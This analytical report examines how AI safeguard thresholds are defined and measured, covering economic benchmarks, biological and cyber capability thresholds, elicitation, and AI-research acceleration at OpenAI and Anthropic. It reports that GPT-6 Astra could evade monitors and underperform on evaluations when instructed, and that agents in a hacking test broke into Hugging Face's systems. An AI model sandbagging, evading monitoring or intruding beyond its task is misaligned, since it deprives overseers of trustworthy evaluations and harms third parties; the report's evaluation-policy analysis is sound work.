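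The AI's share also depends on how much more of the cheaper work people buy. If they bought ten times as much, that work would again be worth 60 units and the AI's share would return to 60%. The share would stay above half only if the quantity grew by a factor of more than 6.7. Whether AI meets a threshold measured at current prices therefore depends on how many more legal letters or translations, for example, consumers want.

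Drafters could avoid this by valuing work at the prices of a stated base year, as statisticians do when they measure economic growth. In the example, the AI's share would stay at 60%. For safeguards, the best base year is one before AI had much effect on the price of the work it does. But fixed prices become less relevant as the economy changes, and new kinds of work have no price in the base year. If drafters updated the prices regularly, an update could put a system back below the threshold.

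### GDPval: wins and ties against professionals

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval* for OpenAI to test AI models on realistic professional tasks. They chose nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP. Within those sectors, they selected the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mainly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with more weight for important and frequent tasks. Workers in the final 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

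Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The results come from 220 of these, five for each occupation. For each task, experts from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and a human professional. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons.

The 47.6% result differs from the charter's standard of "most economically valuable work" in two ways. First, the charter requires a system to *outperform* people, so ties should not count. Second, Patwardhan and colleagues used wages to choose the occupations but gave each occupation the same number of scored tasks. The 47.6% is therefore a share of comparisons, and the corresponding share of wages could be larger or smaller.

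A win rate also leaves out the cost of checking the work. In the study, the average task took a professional 404 minutes, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. Suppose a professional tries the model once and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is the review time, w is the win rate and H is the professional's time without AI. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a professional and had a win rate of 39%. With the time for reviewing and redoing work included, using it made the professional only 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, and using it made the professional slower. By this formula, a model saves time only if its win rate exceeds about 27%, the ratio of review time to working time.

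The win rate also counts a catastrophic failure the same as a report that was usable but slightly worse than the professional's. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losses, or roughly 1.8% of all its work, to be catastrophic, a category that included giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. The average task was worth $361, so if each catastrophe cost $20,000, the damage would cancel the value of everything the model produced.

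### The Remote Labor Index: work a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on complete freelance projects. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, in fields including game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

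Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The AI matches the human if a majority find that its work meets the client's brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it. This test accounts better than prices do for skills that matter only in combination, because an agent gets no credit for finishing most of a project. Evaluators found 36% of the agents' submissions incomplete, including videos that lasted 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes.

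In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year but was still below 50%.

Those percentages weight every project equally. Mazeika and colleagues also added up what the freelancers had charged for the projects each agent completed.

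| Agent, October 2025 | Share of projects | Value of completed projects | Share of total value ($143,991) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |

GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4, but they were worth more. With only four to six successes per agent, this could easily be chance. Manus's share of the value was about half its share of the projects, because it completed cheaper ones. If the same were true of Fable 5.2, its 41.3% of projects would be worth about 20% of the total. That is probably too low, since an agent that completes so many projects is likely to complete some expensive ones. Still, a law that required safeguards at 40% would have to specify whether the threshold was a share of the projects or of their dollar value.

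The index also measures "autoflation", which avoids part of the index-number problem. Autoflation is the percentage fall in the cost of completing the same 240 projects when each one goes to the cheapest acceptable worker, human or AI. In the earlier example, the cost falls from 100 to 46, so autoflation is 54%. The price cut that reduced the AI's share to 13% raises autoflation. But autoflation also rises when computing gets cheaper, even if AI systems can do nothing new.

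### Choosing the occupations, judges and prices

In 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing and web search, and they included more design, audio and video in the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's instructions were also unusually complete, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened them to 42% of their original length on average. A developer could therefore report a high or a low figure for the same model by choosing between two reasonable tests of paid work.

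Both tests leave out much of the economy. GDPval excludes manual work and tasks that depend on conversation or proprietary software. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes tutoring, teamwork and anything physical. The charter's definition has no such exclusions. Suppose computer work accounts for half of all wages, and an AI outperforms people at 80% of it and at nothing else. A developer eager to announce AGI could report the AI's share of computer work, 80%, while one trying to avoid safeguards could report its share of all work, 40%.

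The choice of judges can decide a close result. GDPval's human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. When new graders reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who wanted a particular company to win could have used such clues to favour its model.

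The Remote Labor Index reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but when almost every project fails, evaluators would often agree by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. At an acceptance rate of 41.3%, they would agree by chance only 52% of the time, so a high figure would now be much better evidence of reliable judging. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex. They suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more than the 11 minutes they took on average.

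Presentation also affects the score. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files for formatting errors, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The same gain would have taken Claude Opus 4.1 from 47.6% to 52.6%, past 50%. A developer could keep its score low by leaving such instructions out, or raise it by training on GDPval's 220 scored tasks, which OpenAI has published. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private to prevent developers from training on them.

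Evaluators can also choose how to price the tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues valued tasks at the median US wage for the occupation. They say this probably underestimates what their experienced professionals would cost. Mazeika and colleagues used the prices freelancers reported and did not adjust them for inflation. A developer hoping to stay below a threshold could argue for recent prices, which already reflect cheap AI.

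### Who certifies the result

Before October 2025, OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access by declaring that it had achieved AGI, so it stood to benefit from its own verdict. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella had earlier dismissed AGI milestones that companies award themselves.

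The expert panel's job was to verify a declaration of AGI that OpenAI had already made, which would have protected Microsoft from a premature claim. The rule was in effect conjunctive, since OpenAI and the panel both had to agree. It suits a contract in which one side gains by declaring AGI too early. If the same rule triggered safeguards, a developer could avoid them by never declaring AGI. A safety panel would need the power to start an inquiry itself and enough access to the developer's models to complete it.

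Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a definition of AGI, who profits from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. For GDPval, OpenAI chose the occupations, recruited the graders and tested its own models alongside its competitors'. A competitor's model ranked first, which is some evidence against favouritism, but a regulator would still want an organisation other than OpenAI to run the test.

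He also argues that an economic definition cannot settle whether AGI has arrived without evidence that AI is replacing human labour. Neither test provides this evidence, because a client who would accept an AI's work may still hire a person. But such evidence would be a poor safety trigger. Patwardhan and colleagues note that earlier technologies such as electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so a system could have the relevant abilities long before this appeared in employment figures.

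## Biological and cyber thresholds: one trigger for each danger

Market prices leave out harm, so AI developers base their scaling policies on the harms they fear most and set separate capability thresholds for each. One dangerous ability is enough to trigger safeguards, however weak the model is at everything else. Developers therefore don't have to decide how much a model's weakness in biology offsets its skill at hacking. But the same problem arises within each danger, because building a weapon takes several abilities, and a model can do well on tests of some and badly on tests of others.

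### Across dangers, any one will do

OpenAI attaches different safeguards to each of the three dangers it tracks. A model that reaches High for biology needs protection against biological misuse, and one that reaches High for cybersecurity needs protection against hacking. Each extra trigger adds a chance of a false alarm, but because the safeguards are separate, a harmless model that set off a trigger would usually need only the safeguards for that danger. A false alarm at the Critical level is more disruptive, since it can halt the model's development.

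A disjunctive rule covers only the dangers on the list. OpenAI adds a danger only if it meets all five criteria: there is a plausible route to harm, evaluators can measure the ability, the harm would be severe, the harm was not achievable with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI expects the harm from nuclear weapons to be especially severe, but it has no threshold for them, partly because it cannot fully study them without classified information.

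Anthropic's current table has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. Because none covers cyberattacks, an Anthropic model that hacked as well as OpenAI's Astra would not reach a threshold through that ability alone, though Anthropic could still add safeguards.

Separate triggers can also miss dangers that come from a combination of abilities. OpenAI warns that a model able to hack and work alone for long periods might get past the monitoring that other protections depend on. OpenAI has no threshold for working alone and instead requires a report on safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches High or Critical for any tracked danger.

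### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. The table paraphrases its thresholds for biology and cybersecurity.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, *or* can complete the whole process of making a threat without human help when connected to equipment |
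| Cybersecurity | Removes limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets *or* by automating the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, *or* devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |

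Most of these cells list alternative ways to meet the threshold, but each alternative has several conditions. For example, a model that found serious flaws in only one well-defended system would not qualify under the first alternative for Critical in cybersecurity, which requires "many" such systems.

Anthropic's lower biological threshold resembles OpenAI's High threshold. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold is for novel weapons. Anthropic introduced a version of it in March 2025 and has since changed whom the model must help, how much, and how bad the result must be.

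| In force from | Who gets help | How much help | How bad the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantial | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear |
| February 2026 | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Significant | Far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| May 2026 | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replaces a world-leading specialist, from design to deployment | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

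The May revision, which Anthropic said was meant "to better track the threat model of concern", made the threshold harder to reach in one way and easier in another. A model that gave an expert team significant but partial help with a weapon far worse than COVID-19 would have met the February wording but might not meet the current one. A model that replaced the specialist for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 would meet only the current wording. Neither version is stricter for every model, just as neither humans nor an AI system with an uneven profile is better at every task.

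The current wording does account for uneven abilities, because it compares a team using the model with the same team trying to recruit a specialist. A weakness in the model therefore matters only where the team cannot do the work itself.

### Three tests, three answers

Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they test parts of the work or harmless stand-ins for it. In 2025, these tests gave very different impressions of the same generation of models.

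Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) built the *Virology Capabilities Test* from 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them. Getting a question right required selecting every true statement and no false ones, so small differences in accuracy on individual statements become larger differences in score. With five statements per question, someone who judges each correctly 74% of the time would score 22%, and someone who does so 85% of the time would score 44%.

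Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a small trial in which people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model averaged 63%, and those with only the internet averaged 25%.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or the internet alone. The tasks were harmless but represented steps in a longer procedure. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%).

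| Test | Comparison | Scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | o3 and expert virologists | 43.8% and 22.1% | 2.0 |
| Written plans | People with Claude Opus 4 and people with only the internet | 63% and 25% | 2.5 |
| Laboratory work | Novices with AI and novices with only the internet | 5.2% and 6.6% | 0.8 |

The three ratios average about 1.8, but this number has no useful meaning because the written questions compare a model with experts, while the other two tests compare people who have a model with people who don't. The threshold is about how much help a model gives, and only those two tests come close to measuring that.

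The laboratory trial is the most realistic of the three, but its main result is the least precise. So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the 6.6% completion rate, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about 30% of the time. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are compatible with AI somewhat reducing novices' chances of success or more than doubling them.

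The written tests and the laboratory trial conflict less than they seem to. A model that could not answer the written questions would probably be little use as a laboratory adviser, so failing them is fairly good evidence of safety. Passing them is much weaker evidence of danger, since novices may not know what to ask, and reading an answer doesn't give them the manual skill to carry it out. By mid-2025, the written tests no longer provided evidence of safety, and the laboratory trial had not shown that the danger was real.

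### "Cannot rule out"

Anthropic had to decide before the laboratory results existed. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which include automatic filters for weapons-related requests, programmes that pay outsiders to find ways around them, and tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined that the model had passed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model.

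The "cannot rule out" standard reverses the burden of proof by requiring safeguards unless a developer has evidence that a model is not dangerous. If safeguards were required only after a developer had shown that a model was dangerous, a developer that did little testing would rarely have to act.

The standard still needs a number, because nobody can rule anything out with complete certainty. Let p be the probability that the model is really over the threshold, F the cost of unneeded safeguards and M the expected cost of leaving a dangerous model unguarded. Safeguards are worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

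p > F / (F + M)

Suppose, with invented figures, that unneeded safeguards cost $500 million and a severe attack would cost $200 billion. If an unguarded dangerous model has a 5% chance of leading to such an attack, M is $10 billion. The developer should then add safeguards once p, the probability that the model is dangerous, exceeds about 5%. Developers don't publish such a figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much doubt about a model's safety is enough to trigger safeguards.

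Anthropic's own trial shows how close the judgement can be. People using Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day as Opus 4, scored 42%, 1.7 times the internet group's score. Anthropic did not require the new protections for Sonnet 4. Each group had about ten people, and the margins of error were more than ten points either way, so the trial alone could not have reliably separated the two models.

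In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower threshold, which covers known types of weapon. In November, it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with this verdict in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His doubt seems justified, because ruling out the higher threshold depends heavily on indirect evidence and expert opinion. There are few specialists to compare the model with, and evaluators cannot run the task for which it would replace those specialists.

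OpenAI used the same standard for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later, so by acting early it had introduced safeguards that the model turned out to need.

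### What caution costs

Some of the burdens of caution are now public. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The "cannot rule out" finding was only part of the reason for these measures. OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

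Safeguards also burden users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work at launch, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It first limited access for advanced security work to a small group of testers. This kind of restriction can itself cause harm, since people who repair security flaws need the same abilities as those who exploit them.

It is still hard to say whether the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 were a false alarm. The laboratory trial is some evidence that they were, since it suggests that models of that period did not transform what novices could do. But Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic's decision. A developer that waited for such a trial would have sold the model without those safeguards in the meantime, and would have had newer models to assess by the time the result arrived.

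Developers can also make caution less burdensome by changing the safeguards. A new version of Anthropic's policy took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4. It excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to protect the model's weights against. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change minor. Still, a threshold is only as demanding as the safeguards it triggers, and a developer that can rewrite those safeguards has less reason to dispute a finding that they are required.

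### Running a cyberattack from start to finish

In cybersecurity, evaluators can run the whole task legally and safely. They build a simulated company network, called a cyber range, and let the model try to break in. If the model succeeds, it had enough of every skill the attack required, so evaluators don't have to list or weight the skills.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the institute's hardest cyber range without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A model first completed an easier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended network, in April 2026. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five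 hours*, 2026). Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is right for testing a capability threshold because the threshold is used to decide whether safeguards are needed. The task was also easier than a real attack because no security team was defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released product.

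Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence, but only on this network. The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. To extend the result from one simulated network to "many" real systems, evaluators still have to judge how typical the network is. They avoided having to weight skills, but they had to choose the target and its defences.

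OpenAI had reached its verdict in September from partial tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra clearly outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on that test. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

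Partial tests are still useful because they give earlier warning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside tester's results on real software and hardware, grouped by difficulty.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had some success on these challenges but never solved Zero Energy. A long attack fails if any essential step fails, so success on whole attacks can appear abruptly. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the model gets one try at each. A model that completes each step 70% of the time succeeds in about 3% of attacks. At 95% per step it succeeds in about 60%, and at 99% in about 90%. A developer that tested only whole attacks would see almost no successes until shortly before the model became dangerous. It makes more sense to use partial tests to decide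 when to prepare safeguards, and whole attacks to check whether the model needs them.

### Weak elicitation

All these verdicts assume that evaluators saw the model at its best. Weak elicitation is an easy way to stay below a threshold, because it leaves the product unchanged and looks like ordinary testing. Even the number of attempts can decide the result. A model that solves a problem on 20% of independent attempts falls below a 50% threshold if the evaluator allows one attempt, but it has an 89% chance of solving the problem at least once if the evaluator allows ten.

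OpenAI tries to measure what a determined attacker could get out of a model. It tests a version that almost never refuses, using the highest settings and the best available software for running the model as an agent. If it plans to release the weights, it may also train the model further on the dangerous task. It treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better techniques. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, and it began to track such gaps systematically. It also extended the interval between rounds of evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work, after finishing one round three days late. The longer interval may make testing more thorough, but the results will be older when the next model arrives.

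A model can also weaken elicitation by hiding its ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors and underperform on evaluations, it could do so without being caught. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor, but a low score is weaker evidence of low ability when the model could have hidden its ability. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators can either find an elicitation method that overcomes the underperformance or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

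### Choosing the test that fails

Even a developer that reports its results honestly can choose which ones to rely on. Astra's 0% on Elite challenges in Irregular's table would support a claim that it falls short of the highest level of hacking, but OpenAI rated the model Critical. The difficulty labels also don't form a reliable scale for these models, since Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. A threshold worded as "solves Hard but not Elite challenges" would assume an order that the results don't follow.

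Developers have even more choice of evidence in biology. A developer could cite real findings either way, using the laboratory trial to avoid safeguards or the virology questions to impress investors.

Naming the decisive tests in advance would limit this. OpenAI partly does so by setting "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests before it runs them. The final decision also depends on overall judgement of the evidence. An internal group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. This lets a developer discount misleading test results, but also inconvenient ones. One way to reduce the risk of developers dismissing inconvenient results would be to let any single serious result trigger safeguards, and to require the developer to explain every warning sign before it declares a model below the threshold.

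### Removing an ability from training

A developer can also change the model itself by lowering one ability that a dangerous task needs. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

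This would be gaming if the score had fallen but the danger had not. The danger probably did fall a little, since the model's failure rate on the test doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the removal reversed only about a sixth of the new model's gain over its predecessor. If an attacker could make two independent attempts at each task, an 81% success rate would become 96%, higher than the original model's rate with one attempt. Real attempts are less independent, so retrying would not help with some tasks.

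Whether the removal would change the model's coverage depends on where the threshold is set. A threshold of 85% would have covered the original model but not the released one, while a threshold of 75% would have covered both. There is no sign that Moonshot was trying to get under a particular threshold, and it disclosed the drop, which lets others judge how much the removal achieved.

Removing training material is especially attractive to a developer that publishes its weights, as Moonshot did in November. People who download a model can disable its filters and train away its refusals, but adding an ability it never learned is harder. They could still add it by training the model on the missing material or giving it the relevant documents while it works. Evaluators should therefore retest such a model after a serious attempt to restore the ability, using tools and tasks that the developer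 did not choose. If the score stays low, the removal is an effective safeguard and the developer deserves credit. If a few days of extra training bring back the 90.5%, the threshold should apply to that score, because the lower one describes only the model as released.

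## The AI research threshold: from replacing a researcher to doubling progress

Evaluators can only test harmless stand-ins for a biological attack, but AI developers can observe AI research directly, because their own staff do it with the models every day. They can therefore set a threshold on how fast AI improves, without deciding how much each research skill counts. Since 2025, Anthropic has moved from comparing its models with a junior employee to measuring the pace of progress.

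### Five wordings in sixteen months

Anthropic first adopted a threshold for AI research in October 2024. It warned that AI able to speed up its own development might advance faster than anyone could evaluate it. In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two, and has since rewritten it three times.

| In force from | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025, lower level | AI fully automates the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic |
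| March 2025, upper level | AI dramatically accelerates "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing and efficiency |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same idea, clarified to mean doubled progress in AI capabilities, not doubled productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, *or* progress in capabilities has doubled, plausibly because of automation |

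The lower level set in March 2025 required a model to do every part of a junior researcher's job, so one that did nine tenths of it superbly would not have qualified. Anthropic could rule out that a model had reached this level by showing that it couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. This simpler check worked only while models were too weak to do those tasks. By METR's measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of almost five hours in late 2025, which is within that range.

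In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, in assessments it called "more subjective than we would like". It replaced the threshold two weeks later.

The current version of the threshold can be met in either of two ways. One is full replacement of the research staff. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions that must all be met. Anthropic must observe or expect twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant AI contributions. That rate must also be twice the fastest rate Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

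In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, if computing and efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, effective computing grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, so effective computing grows 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

Under the July revision, Anthropic also would not count the threshold as met if AI only offset a slowdown in research, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. For example, if easy ideas had run out and progress would have halved without AI, AI that restored the old pace would be doubling the rate of research without meeting the threshold. This is a reasonable way to detect runaway improvement, but it means a company could depend on AI for half its progress and still not meet the threshold. If the slowdown had a temporary cause, such as a late delivery of chips, the acceleration would appear all at once when the chips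 arrived.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's versions

OpenAI's High threshold compares a model's effect with giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its Critical threshold, in the April 2025 framework, can be met either by an agent better than human research scientists or by faster progress, with a generation's worth of improvement (such as the step from o1 to o3) taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

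Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also has one outcome threshold and one replacement threshold. AI meets the first when its use has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates. It meets the second when it can fully automate the work of "any team" of Google researchers improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and an uneven system could be able to replace one team while falling far short of replacing them all.

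The three companies could reach different conclusions from the same facts. If AI had tripled a company's progress, that would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's Critical threshold, and whether it met Google's would depend on how "substantially" is interpreted. A system that could replace the whole research staff at three times the cost would fit Anthropic's wording but probably not Google's.

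### Benchmarks and staff surveys

Ruling out the 2025 threshold became harder as models neared the maximum scores on the tests. A LessWrong thread started by wunan notes that by Claude Opus 4.5, all of Anthropic's tests of AI research were close to saturation. So for Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff, mostly heavy users of its coding agent. Their median estimate was that the model doubled their productivity, and their mean estimate was that it more than tripled it. None thought it could fully replace a junior researcher.

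For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 staff whether three months of better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. All 16 said no. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. With answers that far apart, the respondents either did very different work or understood the question differently.

METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its verdict on AI research. It thought the staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at answering such questions. It also objected that the argument left out the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that much of the other evidence was private, including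 Anthropic's own research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

The wording of a survey can change the answer as much as the model does. METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3 times the speed and 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on the question. Value may have risen less because people sped up work that matters little, or used AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A threshold of "twice as productive" would clearly be met if it measured speed, but it is doubtful that it would be met if it measured value.

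In 2026 Anthropic's figures grew larger and harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a reported fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos. Taken literally, the figure means that Anthropic would find its AI as valuable as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings as well as in coding. Redwood Research considers a gain of that kind very unlikely.

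Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that standard economic models still imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

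Benchmarks showed even steeper rises. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. On a recurring test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 reached about 3 times the original speed, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A threshold for the pace of progress could not sensibly use the figure of 52, because it measures only one kind of task that a computer can score.

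Even on Anthropic's test of substituting for its own researchers, a later model scored lower than an earlier one. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an internal system called Model 2. Model 2 is well ahead of Mythos 5 on this test but only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that Anthropic specialised Model 2 for internal work. If so, an index of general ability could miss much of the improvement in the one skill the threshold is about.

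### From "less than two" to "about two"

The slope of the capability index became the main public evidence for the new threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly concluded that progress had not doubled, though SiliconANGLE quotes it as saying "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below the threshold of two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

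Values of 1.97 and 2 are indistinguishable within any reasonable margin of error, but a yes-or-no threshold puts them on opposite sides. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, and also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR based its verdict on unusual access to Anthropic. For eleven weeks ending on 29 October, it had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside the company. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies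 give it free use of their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

| Estimate of the acceleration | Result |
|---|---|
| Slope of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same slope under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
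| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. That would meet Anthropic's threshold, which requires only that the doubling be substantially due to automation, but not a threshold that required AI alone to double the pace.

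Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety.

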